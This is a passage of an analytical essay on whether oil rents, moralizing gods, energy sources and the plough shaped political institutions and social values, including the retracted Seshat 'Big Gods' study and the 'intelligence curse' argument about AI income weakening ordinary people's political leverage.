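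In *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz describe another view, that oil money stabilises whatever kind of government already exists. This fits the evidence better than the claim that oil destroys democracy. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross argues for a similarly limited conclusion, that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

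### Norway, Botswana and the institutions that came first

If oil strengthens whatever government is in place, its effect should depend on whether democracy came first. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, estimated how democratic a set of countries would have been without their largest oil discoveries. On average, the countries ended up 8% less democratic than estimated, but India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 using V-Dem's data. They also found signs of a resource curse when they left earlier institutions that promote democracy out of the analysis, so some of oil's apparent effect may come from those institutions.

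Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. Its state investment fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and a press that watched the government closely.

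Botswana depended on minerals even more than Norway did on fuel. In 1995 its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, were worth 35% of national income, the highest share on Ross's list, while Norway's fuel exports were worth 13%. Botswana had held its first general election in 1965, before anyone found a large diamond deposit there, and its chiefs had long discussed public business in open assemblies. The country kept holding elections after the diamond income arrived, but one party won every national election until 2024, when it lost and gave up power.

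These two countries are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often good institutions are enough. A newer case is Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that oil has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics the way the theory suggests, though it may be too early to tell.

Norway and Botswana also still needed their people. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norwegian government revenue at about 30%. Most of the rest depends on people working, so Norwegian voters have never had to rely on their institutions alone.

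### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. They expect that AI capable of most valuable work will require enormous investment and remain under the control of a few companies and countries. Governments and firms would then earn their income from AI and gain little by investing in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

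A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If machines did the work, the government would collect more by spending the same money on power stations and data centres. Drago and Laine say that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI would remove the first reason, and Drago and Laine expect the second to weaken too.

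They don't think this outcome is inevitable, and they recommend stronger democratic institutions and technology that makes people more productive without replacing them. They would treat it as a warning sign of the curse if AI companies' share of government revenue approached the share that oil has in countries like Saudi Arabia, where it is about 75%. Taxes on all companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. The sign is imperfect, since oil's share in Norway is 30%, which is also well above that average.

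Their best historical example is Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Rulers who didn't depend on taxes could therefore treat their people well or badly. Eibl and Hertog believe rulers spent more on welfare where they had reason to fear a revolt.

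### How far AI resembles oil

An oil exporter sells mainly to foreigners, so its income doesn't depend on its own people having money. Many of an AI company's customers live on wages or sell to people who do. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich owners could trade land, energy and machines with one another, and that much of the economy could run without ordinary consumers. That is possible if machines do nearly all work, but while people still do most physical work, their spending would remain a large part of demand. A country whose AI companies sold mostly abroad would resemble an oil state much sooner.

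Some jobs might also survive because people prefer a human to do them. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but argue that governments would have little reason to fund schools. Their argument is convincing only if voters can't make governments fund them.

Ownership may be a more important difference. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to protect dictators when governments took the profits from private companies. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so on this evidence AI would strengthen rulers only if they could tax or seize the income. Unlike the owner of an oil field, an AI company can copy its software and build its next data centre in another country. Its existing data centres are easier to control, because they are large and stop working without electricity. They also need advanced chips, which gives chip makers and their host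 countries some power over an AI state. The general public gets little power from any of these constraints.

High profits from AI are not certain either. Oil rents are large partly because cheap oil is scarce and exporters have colluded to keep prices up. If many companies sold similar AI systems, competition would push prices down towards costs, and customers would get most of the benefit. Drago and Laine's argument depends on control of AI staying concentrated.

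AI might be worse than oil in another respect. Rulers of oil states know that their wells may run dry or that demand may fall, which gives them a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do now. Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out, so that reason would disappear.

Oil states still need soldiers, officials and some workers, and these few people can bring down a ruler. The Shah of Iran spent much of his oil income on the military, yet in late 1978 strikes by oil workers halted the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace soldiers and officials too, and think that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. If they are right, the danger is greater than the history of oil states suggests. That history can't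 be used to test this part of their argument, because no oil state has been able to do without loyal soldiers.

AI income may also arrive first in countries that are already democracies, where oil has done little measurable harm. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the resource curse, but they doubt that it is enough. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people might fall behind rivals that didn't. The record of oil-rich democracies is reassuring about the effects of a large new source of income, but less so about losing the income from people's work, because their citizens still had work that others wanted.

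### When governments control the income

The rentier mechanism depends on a surplus that a government can take without needing many workers. Under this mechanism, dictatorships would become harder to remove if such income replaced taxes on wages. Their rulers might still pay generous benefits, but only while they feared a revolt or chose to be kind. Established democracies would probably change less at first, because voters would already have a say in how the government used the money.

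The timing of AI's political effects would depend on who received the income from it. Oil was valuable for decades before it had a clear effect on democracy, and the effect appeared only after governments gained control of the profits. If AI followed the same pattern, its political effects could come long after its economic ones, and a decision to nationalise or heavily tax AI companies could matter more than the release of a new model. If private owners kept the income, the rentier mechanism would not strengthen governments, and we could learn little from oil states about what the owners might do with their power.

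## Moralizing gods and the treatment of missing data

The regularities described so far concern power and wealth. Forecasting values also requires knowing whether beliefs about right and wrong lead social change or follow it. In the best-known attempt to find out from a historical database, researchers asked whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies grow large or arose after they were large. They published their answer in Nature in 2019 and retracted the paper two years later because of how they had treated missing data.

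### The Big Gods hypothesis

The Big Gods hypothesis, which the psychologist Ara Norenzayan helped develop, holds that belief in powerful, punishing gods helped make large societies possible. Everyone in a village soon learns who cheats, but in a city of strangers people can enjoy what others provide and give nothing in return. According to the hypothesis, people cheat less if they believe that a god is watching and will punish them, so groups with such a god cooperated better and grew larger.

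The dispute is about supernatural punishment for wronging other people. People in small societies also believe in gods and spirits, but many of these mainly punish neglected sacrifices or broken taboos. Researchers distinguish a moralizing high god, who created or governs the universe and enforces morality, from broad supernatural punishment, which also includes punishment by lesser spirits and impersonal forces such as karma.

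### A threshold near one million people

In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues used Seshat data on 414 societies in 30 regions. They scored social complexity from 0 to 1, with China under the Qing dynasty at 1. They counted a society as having moralizing gods if it had a moralizing high god or if its people believed that supernatural forces punished unfairness, broken agreements or disloyalty to the group.

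Twenty regions had evidence of belief in moralizing gods before colonial rule, the earliest from Egypt in about 2800 BCE. For 12 of them, the team could compare the growth of complexity before and after the belief appeared, and growth had been more than five times as fast before. In ten of the 12, the belief appeared within a century of complexity passing 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. The team concluded that moralizing gods did not cause the initial growth, though they might have helped hold large empires together. Frequent or centrally organised rituals appeared on average 1,100 years before moralizing gods, and the team suggested that the rituals had mattered more.

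Whitehouse and colleagues argued that people could have recorded a belief in moralizing gods earlier if they had held it, because writing came before moralizing gods in nine of the 12 regions, by an average of 400 years. This was their reply to the objection that earlier beliefs may have left no trace.

### How "unknown" became "absent"

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the computer code behind this result. Seshat's coders had marked 490 of the 801 observations, or 61%, as "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code changed all of these to "absent" before the analysis, and the original paper did not mention the change. According to an earlier draft of the critique, *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies* (2019), the coders had found evidence of absence in only 12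 cases. The Middle Yellow River valley in China was the only one of the 12 regions where a known absence came before the first recorded presence.

An invented example shows why this matters. A society grows for four centuries and acquires writing in the last.

| Century | Population | Entry for moralizing gods | Entry after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | unknown | absent |
| Second | 40,000 | unknown | absent |
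| Third | 300,000 | unknown | absent |
| Fourth | 1,200,000 | present | present |

If people keep a belief once they have it, the original entries allow the belief to have been present from the first century or to have begun in the second, third or fourth. Recoding the unknown entries as absent selects the latest of these dates, so the population appears to have grown 240-fold before anyone believed in moralizing gods. If the belief began in the second century, the population grew thirtyfold afterward, which is what the Big Gods hypothesis predicts. Dropping the unknown entries doesn't help either, because it leaves one observation and nothing to compare it with.

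In the real data, the gaps were concentrated in small societies. Societies with a known entry averaged 3.9 million people and almost always had writing, while those without one averaged about 7,000 people and had no writing. Of the 390 observations with a complexity score below 0.4, only eight had any information about moralizing gods. Treating gaps as absences therefore largely assumed the conclusion.

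The 400-year lead of writing is also weaker than it looks, because two regions account for most of it. In one, the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, writing appeared in about 2500 BCE, disappeared, and returned in 300 BCE, the same century as the first recorded moralizing gods. In the other ten regions, the gods appear at about the same time as writing or soon after. People may also write for some time before anyone describes what their gods punish, and those descriptions may not survive. Images of the Mesopotamian sun god Shamash, for example, are about 500 years older than the first texts that name him.

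### Moving the gods back by a century

Beheim and colleagues then dated the first appearance of moralizing gods in each region one century earlier, the smallest step possible with the data. With this change, complexity grew faster after the gods appeared than before, which reversed the original result.

Patrick Savage, one of the original authors, objected to this test in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (2019). In six of the 12 regions, the new beliefs came from complex neighbouring societies at dates historians know. Moving those dates back implies that Zoroastrianism reached Pakistan a century before the Persian empire that brought it. In the other six regions, Savage found that a shift of one century did not reverse the result anywhere. A shift of three centuries reversed it in two regions, and reversing it in three required a shift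 of five centuries.

Savage is right about those six regions, but they also distort the original result. When an empire conquered a region, Seshat gave the region the empire's population. The Deccan in India therefore goes from 20,000 people in 400 BCE to 18 million a century later, then back to 20,000. The original analysis counted this jump as growth before moralizing gods appeared, although the gods and the 18 million people arrived with the same empire. Without the six regions, Beheim and colleagues found no significant difference between growth in the seven centuries before the gods appeared and in the seven after. When they dated the gods 300 years earlier, growth was again faster after the gods appeared. The result for the remaining regions therefore depends on how long people held these beliefs before anyone recorded them, which nobody knows.

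The critics also tried to estimate this delay using only the known entries, and calculated that moralizing gods probably emerged about 960 years before the first records of them. But 299 of the 311 known entries are "present". A single text can show that a belief existed, while showing that it didn't takes a full description of a people's religion. A model fitted to such data will predict moralizing gods almost everywhere. The title of the critics' 2019 draft claimed that the gods came first, but in the published critique they conclude only that the million-person threshold is an artefact of the recoding. The evidence for that narrower conclusion is strong.

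### The retraction and the "retake"

The original authors retracted their paper in July 2021. In their notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) reprints, they accept that they should have labelled many entries "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start rather than converting unknown entries during the analysis, but they say their revised data still strongly support the original finding. Bret Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing.

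The team published a corrected version, which it calls a "retake", as *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022). The paper again reports that the largest increases in complexity came before Big Gods. A companion paper, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), replaces the yes-or-no variable with a score based on seven features, including whether morality is the gods' main concern, whether punishment is certain and whether it applies to rulers. The score starts at 1 and halves for each missing feature, so a religion that lacks three of them scores 0.125.

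On average, moralizing religion scores rose about 300 years after a region's polities passed the level of complexity typical of a society of 200,000 people. Neither complexity nor moralizing religion predicted later growth in the other, but cavalry, other military technology and farm yields predicted both. The team concludes that war and farming produced large states and moralizing religions separately, which would explain why the two tend to occur together.

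Turchin and colleagues also tested whether weaker beliefs had helped societies grow at an earlier stage. They dated the first sign of any of the seven features, which appeared on average about 1,000 years before morality became the gods' main concern. Even this early sign had no significant effect on later complexity. This result is the team's best reply to the critics, provided the dates of the early signs are roughly right.

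Those dates depend heavily on inference. If the coders had good evidence that a feature was absent at one time, they usually assumed it had been absent earlier too, unless conquest, migration or close contact had changed the culture quickly. For the Paris Basin from 3200 to 27 BCE, they inferred that morality was not the gods' main concern, because no known European polytheism before Christianity had gods whose main concern was morality. They also inferred that people there expected supernatural punishment for breaking oaths, because peoples with related languages used similar oath formulas.

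This is much better than changing every gap to "absent". But each judgement about the Paris Basin fills more than thirty centuries, so counting the entries greatly overstates the evidence. The team got the same overall result when it left out the inferred entries, although this removed many of the early and little-known societies that matter most.

In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* (2023), Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner argue that the question remains unresolved and object that "inferred absent" replaced most of the missing values without support from the historical record. In their reply, *Big Gods and big science* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues cite more than 400 pages of narratives and tables as justification for the codes, and note that they left some entries unknown, such as those for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta.

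### What the two sides still dispute

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In the new coding, nine indigenous religions had no moralizing punishment, 16 had a limited amount and two had a lot. Supporters of the Big Gods hypothesis likewise say that small and large societies differ in degree. The two sides still disagree about whether the stronger forms of belief helped societies grow.

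Ethnographic data can fill some of the gaps, but they have their own problems. The original analysis implied that only about 2% of societies of below-median complexity would have moralizing gods. In *Pulotu*, a database of the religions of Austronesian peoples, who live on islands from Madagascar to Easter Island, 27 of 74 politically simple societies had them. Some of these peoples may have picked up the idea from Christians or Muslims before anyone described their religion. But missionaries often wrote the descriptions, and some were unwilling to see anything like their own faith in a "pagan" one.

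Researchers can also use a family tree of languages to estimate earlier beliefs, as Opie and Atkinson did for grain and taxation. Watts and colleagues (2015) did this for Austronesian societies in *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods precede the evolution of political complexity*. According to Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity*, belief in supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity, and belief in supreme gods came after it. This supports only the broader form of the Big Gods hypothesis, in which lesser spirits can have the same effect as big gods. It may also be compatible with the retake, because the study only separated societies up to simple chiefdoms from more complex ones. Fear of spirits could have helped chiefdoms grow without much affecting the growth of empires.

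The method has had some success with politics. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (2021) describes a study in which researchers inferred that the ancestors of Oceanic peoples had no authority above the local community. Archaeologists have found only small settlements from that period, which supports the inference. They can't use excavations in the same way to check inferences about when people began to fear punishment by spirits.

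More documented cases of societies without moralizing gods would do most to settle the dispute. The best source would be detailed accounts by literate outsiders who met small societies before missionaries did. If many of those societies later grew large without moralizing gods, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis. It would gain support if societies that already had such gods grew faster than similar neighbours that didn't. Experiments can test whether belief in these gods makes people cooperate, as it must if it helped build states that way. Turchin and colleagues describe the results so far as mixed, and note that reminders of non-religious moral rules may encourage cooperation just as well as religious ones.

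### When a missing record is evidence of absence

A missing record is sometimes good evidence that a belief was absent. It depends on how likely the belief was to leave a record:

chance of belief, given no record = p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

Here p is the chance that people held the belief, as estimated before anyone looks at the records, and q is the chance that such a belief would have left a surviving record. Suppose p is 50%. In a society with a large surviving literature, q might be 90%, and finding no record lowers the chance of belief to 9%. In a society without writing, q might be 2%, and finding no record lowers the chance only to 49.5%. The retracted paper in effect set the chance of belief to zero in both cases.

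Gaps in the data on war or wealth usually do less harm than gaps in the data on beliefs, because weapons, walls and houses can survive for thousands of years without written records. Evidence about beliefs survives mostly where people could write or where literate visitors described them. To learn whether values changed before or after societies became large, researchers need to know what people believed while societies were still small, and most of those people left no texts. Adding more societies that lacked writing wouldn't solve this. When values appear to follow institutions by a few centuries, part of the delay may be the time it took for anyone to record those values.

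Neither explanation of moralizing gods depends directly on the value of labour. If the Big Gods hypothesis is right, these beliefs mattered because people had to cooperate with strangers whom nobody could watch, so better surveillance or law enforcement would make the beliefs less useful. If Turchin and colleagues are right, military competition favoured religions that held large populations together, and that pressure would weaken if military strength stopped depending on population. In either case, people might keep the beliefs long after these conditions changed, and the databases can't yet show how long.

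## Energy, the plough and social values

Values concerning hierarchy, violence and the roles of men and women may also outlast the conditions that favoured them. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris argues that these values adapt to the way a society gets its energy. Three economists who studied the plough found that attitudes to women's work can last for generations after the farming methods that shaped them have disappeared.

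### One set of values for each source of energy

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) divides history into three ages. People first lived by hunting and gathering, then by farming, and in the past two centuries increasingly by burning coal, oil and gas. The table's energy figures and short descriptions of each age's typical values come from a summary of the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The energy figures include fuel and materials as well as food.

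| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | about 5,000 kcal | up to 30,000 kcal | over 230,000 kcal |
| Political hierarchy | mostly rejected | accepted | rejected in principle |
| Unequal wealth | mostly rejected | accepted | accepted within limits |
| Men's authority over women | accepted, but mild | strongly accepted | increasingly rejected |
| Violence | acceptable in some disputes | acceptable mainly for rulers | mostly rejected |

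Morris writes that "each age gets the thought it needs", and he thinks competition between societies produced this pattern. More energy supports larger and denser populations, which have to organise themselves in new ways. People try out different values, and societies whose values suit their new organisation tend to replace or absorb the others.

Foragers own little and can walk away from a leader who bullies them. Farmers have to stay near their fields, and the societies that coordinated many farmers won wars and grew rich, so values that justified obedience spread. Farm families also had many children, which kept women at home, while men did the heavy outdoor work. Industry later made muscle less important, and contraception and household machines gave women more time for other work.

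### Data, examples and three ages

Morris bases part of his argument on numbers, including estimates of energy use that he made for an index of social development in an earlier book. He also cites rates of violent death, modern opinion polls and average Gini coefficients of 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farmers. But Gini coefficients don't show whether people approved of inequality, and slaves and peasants may have hated an arrangement that their masters called natural.

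The evidence on values themselves is much thinner. Archaeological remains seldom reveal what foragers believed, and ancient writers were biased. Ethnographers give the best descriptions, but the foragers they met had already been in contact with farmers or industrial societies. Morris therefore relies on examples, such as the !Kung San of southern Africa, who mock anyone who tries to give orders. He groups societies into three deliberately simplified "ideal types" and doesn't test his theory on a sample of societies coded for their values.

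Three types of economy also provide very few independent tests. Farming began separately in several regions, but fossil-fuel industry began only once, in northern Europe, and spread from there by trade, conquest and imitation. This is an extreme form of Galton's problem. Incomes rose and literacy and contraception spread in the same period, so researchers can't tell from one transition which of these changed people's values.

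We also can't predict which way values will move just from knowing that energy use will rise again. Hierarchy became more acceptable when energy per person rose about sixfold between the most successful foragers and the most successful farmers, but less acceptable when energy per person later rose nearly eightfold.

Inequality rose long after farming began, which also raises doubt about Morris's account of the first transition. His theory could allow for this delay, because he expects dense populations to matter more than the first crops. But in that case, population and organisation explain more than the source of energy does.

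### Objections and replies

Morris's book includes responses from four critics. One of them, the classicist Richard Seaford, points to classical Athens, a farming society whose citizens governed themselves. Pitetti (2017) quotes Seaford's view that Athens challenges the model rather than merely qualifies it, in a review of the book titled *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that the only question is how much simplification a problem requires. He also treats Athens as a special case because it was a trading city that drew extra energy from abroad, and its democracy excluded women and slaves.

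Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, finds this explanation incomplete because Morris doesn't say how imported goods made people more egalitarian. Ranalli suggests that trade made them so by rewarding individual initiative and creating a demand for laws that bound everyone. If he is right, how people organise their work matters more than how much energy they use. Ranalli also objects that Morris leaves out herders, who repeatedly conquered and ruled farming societies. Warriors and peasants in the same kingdom could then hold quite different views of violence and rank, which makes a single set of "farming values" hard to defend.

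Seaford's second objection is that Morris treats competition and efficiency as the forces behind all cultural change, and so makes the ideology of modern capitalism look natural. Morris answers that people mostly learn from experience and that scholars exaggerate the power of ideology. Seaford's objection suggests a rival explanation, in which values spread because they help rulers rather than because they help whole societies survive, though it doesn't show that Morris's theory is false. Both explanations predict that rulers of farming societies would praise obedience, so to tell them apart Morris would need cases where the interests of rulers and societies diverged.

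The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. She argues that people who hold a value believe it is right, and that they could hardly go on holding it if they saw it only as a tool for survival. Morris denies that some ages had correct values and others mistaken ones. Ranalli sides with Korsgaard, and remarks that the long survival of a society like ancient Rome is little consolation to its slaves. A forecaster doesn't have to settle what is right, but if people can revise their values by arguing about it, values may change even when the economy doesn't.

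### Was there time for selection?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that competition shaped the values of foragers and farmers but doubts that it shaped modern ones. In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that farming lasted for a few hundred generations and industry has lasted fewer than a dozen, and that most people in industrial societies are too rich for poverty to eliminate them.

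A simple model shows why the number of generations matters. Suppose that one society in a hundred holds a new value, and that the value gives it an advantage of s in each generation. Then

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ

With an advantage of 5% per generation, the value takes 94 generations, or more than two thousand years, to reach half of all societies. After 12 generations, fewer than 2% of societies hold it. To reach half in 12 generations, it would need an advantage of about 47%. Societies can also copy successful neighbours, which is faster, but this requires people to change their minds rather than be replaced by others.

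Hanson says that the World Values Survey, a series of opinion surveys in many countries, has recorded the same people changing their values over time, largely as they became richer. He guesses that human values depend on wealth. In his account, farming societies used fear, religion and conformity to make people behave in ways that suited farming, and rich people feel these pressures less and drift back towards the values of foragers. This would explain why modern values look more like foragers' values than farmers'. His guess relies on the same three ages as Morris's theory.

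Falling birth rates are another problem for Morris's theory, since values that lead to fewer children don't look well adapted. He replies that their long-term effects are not yet known. That is true, but it makes the theory hard to test on the only age with good surveys.

### The plough and women's work

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested a much narrower claim, made by the economist Ester Boserup in 1970. She argued that ploughing gave men an advantage in farming, because pulling a plough or controlling the animal that pulls it takes upper-body strength. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which women often did, and it is hard to look after children while working with a team of oxen. Women in plough societies therefore worked mostly at home, and people came to think that they belonged there. In hoe-farming societies, women did much of the work in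 the fields. Morris misses this difference because he puts all farmers in a single category.

The Ethnographic Atlas records whether 1,156 societies used the plough. Of these, 997 did not, 141 had it before European contact and 18 adopted it afterwards. The Atlas also rates who did the farm work on a five-point scale, from men only to women only. Women did a smaller share in plough societies, which scored 0.88 points lower after allowing for differences in climate, livestock and political development.

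To connect this with the present, Alesina and colleagues matched 7,612 modern languages to societies in the Atlas. They used population maps to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors ploughed. The table shows, in percentage points, how outcomes differ between people with and without such ancestry.

| Outcome and comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **Women in the labour force** | | |
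| Between countries | −12.4 | 3.0 |
| Between countries, with the crop instrument | −21.6 | 5.3 |
| Within countries, from opinion surveys | −0.2 | 3.1 |
| Within districts of eight countries, from censuses | −4.0 | 1.9 |
| Daughters of immigrants to the United States | −4.3 to −6.2 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| **Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs** | | |
| Within continents | +19.3 | 3.3 |
| Within countries | +10.0 | 5.9 |
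| Children of immigrants in Europe | +7.0 to +9.4 | 3.3 to 3.8 |

In countries where everyone had plough ancestry, women also owned fewer firms and their share of seats in parliament was about 5 percentage points lower, after allowing for income. But plough ancestry accounts for only 6% of the variation between countries in women's work. It can't explain differences within western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors ploughed.

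The comparisons within countries give weaker results. The surveys show almost no difference in women's work, perhaps because they record people's districts but not their ethnic groups. The censuses, which record ethnic groups, show a clearer difference. That difference is absent in Mongolia, where herding mattered far more than farming, and in the Philippines, where the team could not explain its absence.

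### What the crop instrument adds

Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this possibility, the study used an instrument based on how well the ancestors' land suited two groups of crops. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and two kinds of millet do, because farmers have to prepare a lot of land for them in a short time. With this instrument, the estimated effect on women's work rose from 12.4 points to 21.6.

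The larger figure is doubtful. If the two measures of suitability influence women's work only through the plough, they should imply the same effect, but a standard test rejects the hypothesis that they do. This may be because, in the regressions, land suited to sorghum and millet had no clear effect on whether people adopted the plough, yet is associated with a rate of women's work 19 points higher today. Something else about such land, or the people who lived on it, must contribute to that difference.

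Land suited to wheat, barley and rye raised the share of people with plough ancestry by 0.74 and lowered women's work by 10.6 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an effect of about 14 points, close to the result of the simple comparison between countries. This estimate is more believable than the one of 21.6 points, although it assumes that wheat land affects women's work only through the plough.

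### Children of immigrants

Plough farming might affect women today through laws, employers and industries as well as through beliefs. Alesina and colleagues separated the effect of beliefs from the others by studying people whose parents had immigrated. The daughters of immigrants to the United States face broadly the same laws and job markets, whatever their parents' country of origin. Those whose parents came from countries with a history of plough farming were still less likely to work. Wives were also less likely to work if their husband's parents came from such a country.

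The gap among all daughters of immigrants is 35–50% of the gap between countries. The team takes this as a rough estimate of the share of the plough's effect that comes from beliefs parents pass on. European data on attitudes suggest a similar share, but the estimated effect there falls by about half without a control for income in the parents' country. Immigrants are also not typical of the countries they leave, and many live among people from the same country, who may help keep old customs going.

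### Are these results spatial noise?

The economist Morgan Kelly argues that the results of studies like this one often reflect geography rather than history, which is a form of Galton's problem. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he scattered 200 points over a square and gave each point two unrelated values. For both variables, neighbouring points had similar values, with the similarity fading out over three-tenths of the square's width. In nearly half of his regressions, the estimate was more than twice its standard error, instead of in about 5%. With such data, the estimate would have to be 5.5 times its standard error to keep false positives to 5%.

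Kelly then replaced the main historical variable in published studies with artificial variables of this kind. In the plough study's simplest regression, the artificial variable outperformed the real one about 10% of the time. The plough did better than most random patterns, but the result is much less certain than the original statistics implied.

Conley and Kelly (2024) retested 30 studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Adding controls for world region and distance from the equator raised the plough study's p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the plough had no effect, from below 0.001 to 0.045. When they compared the result with simulated variables that clustered in the same way as plough ancestry, the p-value was 0.085. With their full correction, only two of the 30 studies remained significant at the 5% level. Kelly examined 25 studies in *Understanding Persistence*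 and found that controls for spatial trends typically reduced the effects by more than half.

As Conley and Kelly acknowledge, these tests don't show that the plough had no effect. Region and latitude account for 63% of the variation in plough ancestry, so controlling for them removes most of the variation that could reveal a real effect. Alesina and colleagues had also found that their results held within continents, and when they excluded either Europe or sub-Saharan Africa.

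The best defence of the plough hypothesis is the evidence on immigrants' children who live in the same places but whose parents came from different countries, because local conditions can't easily explain differences between them. But the parents' countries are still clustered geographically, and neighbouring countries share religions and family customs as well as ploughs. The immigrant data are therefore good evidence that people inherit attitudes to women's work, but weaker evidence that those attitudes began with the plough.

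### How quickly do values change?

Morris's theory implies that values change when technology does, while the plough study implies that they persist after technology changes. They can both be right, because Morris describes the average values of an age and the plough study describes differences between peoples. If women's employment rises from 40% to 60% in one country and from 52% to 72% in another, it has risen by 20 points in both, but the gap between them is still 12 points.

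Average behaviour can apparently change within decades while differences between groups last for generations. Among American women aged 35 to 44, the share in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, a larger change than the estimated effect of the plough. Yet when Alesina and colleagues repeated their analysis with data from the 1950s and 1960s, they found effects of about the same size as in 2000.

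The immigrant data suggest that inherited differences last longer when laws and neighbours support them. If moving to a new country halved the gap in each generation, a gap of 12.4 points would fall to 6.2 among the immigrants' children and 0.8 after four generations. In the countries they left, the gap could last much longer. This is only an illustration, because the study covers one generation of children and can't show whether the decline continues.

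Old habits don't always persist, even where people stay in the same place. In the northeastern United States in the early nineteenth century, women's small role in farming led to more paid work, because they were available when factories opened and many took jobs there.

Behaviour may also change faster than belief. Morris recalls a research trip to Kenya, where he had planned not to employ poor local people as servants but soon hired women to carry water and cook. He treats this as an example of values adapting to a farming society. Pitetti objects that Kenya belongs to the same global economy as England, and that the trip only made Morris notice inequalities he had already accepted. At most, Morris's example shows that a person can change his behaviour within days.

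The speed of adjustment varies across this evidence. The American figures show that behaviour can shift substantially in twenty years, and the surveys that Hanson cites suggest that people can change their values within a lifetime. Competition between societies, which is Morris's mechanism, would normally take far longer.

### A future of copied minds

Hanson extends the comparison of foragers and farmers to a future economy of brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Owners could copy an emulation as easily as other software, and Hanson expects so many copies that wages would fall to subsistence, which for an emulation is roughly the cost of running it. Copies that earned slightly less than others would then disappear, as poor farming communities once did. This would reverse the effects of growing rich and make selection strong again.

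Emulations could also run much faster than human brains, so many generations could pass in a short time. In the earlier example, a value with a 5% advantage took 94 generations to spread from 1% of societies to half. If a new generation of copies appeared every month, the same spread would take emulations less than eight years.

The claim that a fourth age will have its own values because the first three did is only an analogy. Hanson adds that selection works only when competitors differ, pass on their differences and are poor enough for small disadvantages to matter. Researchers could check whether a real population of machines met these conditions. Current AI models are not copies of human brains, and developers decide which ones to train, copy and retire. Selection would therefore favour whatever the developers and their customers wanted, which might not be what helps a poor worker survive.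 Hanson's argument also can't show exactly which values would win, and there is no historical case to test it on.

### When strength and skill lose their value

Boserup's mechanism depends on the value of labour, particularly on whether men or women are better at the most important work. Morris thinks women gained equality partly because brainpower replaced muscle. If machines took over cognitive work first, physical strength might matter more again in the remaining jobs, although nursing, cleaning and many other physical jobs don't favour men. If machines then did nearly all work, neither sex would have an advantage and this source of unequal norms would disappear. The norms could still last for generations, especially where laws and customs supported them.

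If Hanson is right that values depend on wealth, an AI economy's effect on human values would depend on who received the income from the machines. People who became richer would keep moving away from the values of farming societies, while people who lost their income might move back towards them.

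## How the nine cases compare as evidence

The evidence for the nine regularities varies greatly in quality, and the table ranks them from best to worst supported on a scale from A to D. An A would require a natural experiment, in which an event changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The result would also have to be the same in several places and be confirmed by independent researchers. None of the nine meets this standard. A B means at least one test comes close to a natural experiment, although serious doubts remain. A C means the pattern is probably real but its cause is uncertain, and a D means the question can't yet be settled with the available data.

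The numbers of independent cases are rough judgements. Each is the number of separate origins, regions or shocks, which is far lower than the number of rows in the data.

| Outcome and claimed cause | Database | Input | Roughly independent cases | Strongest test | Main weakness | Grade and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
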